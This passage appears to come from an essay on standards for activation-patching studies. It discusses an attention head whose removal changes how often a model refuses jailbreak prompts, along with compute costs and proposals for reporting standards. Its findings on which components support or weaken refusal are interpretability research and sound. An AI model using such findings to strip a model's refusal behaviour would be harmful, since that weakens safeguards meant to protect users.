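- On yes-or-no questions about geography, where refusal plays no part, the head scores −0.27. Twenty random heads from nearby layers score between −0.04 and +0.05 on the refusal pairs.
- Noising three earlier heads that support refusal has an effect of +0.50, and head 22.5 then stops writing against refusal. Noising all four heads together gives +0.35, whereas adding the separate scores would give +0.20.

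The jailbreak prompts reverse the practical conclusion. On these prompts the compliance token is more probable than the refusal token, so the head works against compliance, and replacing its output with the mean moves the logit difference from −1.0 to −1.3. In full answers, the model refuses 81 of the 300 jailbreaks with the head intact and 66 without it. Removing the head has little to offer on plain harmful requests, where the refusal token is already about 55 times as probable as the compliance token.

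A report could fairly summarize the result as "On the prompts we tested, head 22.5 lowers whichever answer is ahead. Removing it made the model refuse fewer jailbreaks." The score is still −0.3, but the report no longer recommends removing the head.

### Cost

A report like this is practical for a few components. With 200 pairs, patching one head in both directions takes 400 runs, and doing the same for twenty control heads takes 8,000. But for a full sweep of every connection, Méloux and colleagues count two runs per connection and prompt, or about 13 million runs for the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small and 200 prompts. For this reason, they measured exact scores only in that model.

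This suggests using gradient estimates for the search, then measuring the patching effects of the components that the paper names. Resampling adds little computation if the researchers save each prompt's scores, since they can recompute the averages without running the model again. Testing every resampled circuit for faithfulness does require new runs. So does generating long answers, which is likely to use the most compute in a safety study.

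Lan and colleagues leave open how to scale verification to frontier models, where exhaustive tests would take too much compute. A partial answer is to run only the tests that the claim requires. Behavioural tests are necessary for recommending that a component be removed, but not for claiming only that an activation matters for one contrast.

### Whether a standard would come too early

Researchers still disagree about replacement values, metrics and even what a circuit is, so a fixed standard could make current habits mandatory. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that following them should never count as proof that a study is correct. They argue that waiting would leave the field with many results too varied to organise later. Lin and Liu reply that they only ask authors to state the assumptions their interventions already make, and don't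 prescribe a causal framework.

These replies work better for disclosure than for rules about method. In their invented audit, Lan and colleagues reject the medical study because it used probability, and in their general checklist they prefer the logit difference. A reviewer who applied that rule mechanically would reject a study of whether the model gives any label at all, for which the logit difference between two labels is the wrong metric. Reviewers could also come to apply Méloux and colleagues' tentative minimum for the overlap between resampled circuits mechanically.

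Lin and Liu also consider the risk that authors will paste in standard paragraphs about assumptions, and they want reviewers to tell real tests from empty ones. Reporting the logits of both answers in every run is more useful than stating that the metric is suitable, because numbers are harder to fake out of habit and readers can use them to calculate the effect under another metric, sign convention or order of averaging.

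Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, a standard called MIAME that lists the minimum information needed to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment (a measurement of the activity of many genes at once). A similar standard for patching would specify what researchers publish and leave them free to choose the replacement value. If they published the prompts, code and per-prompt outputs, others could re-score old experiments if researchers later adopted a different metric, though a new replacement value would still require running the model again.
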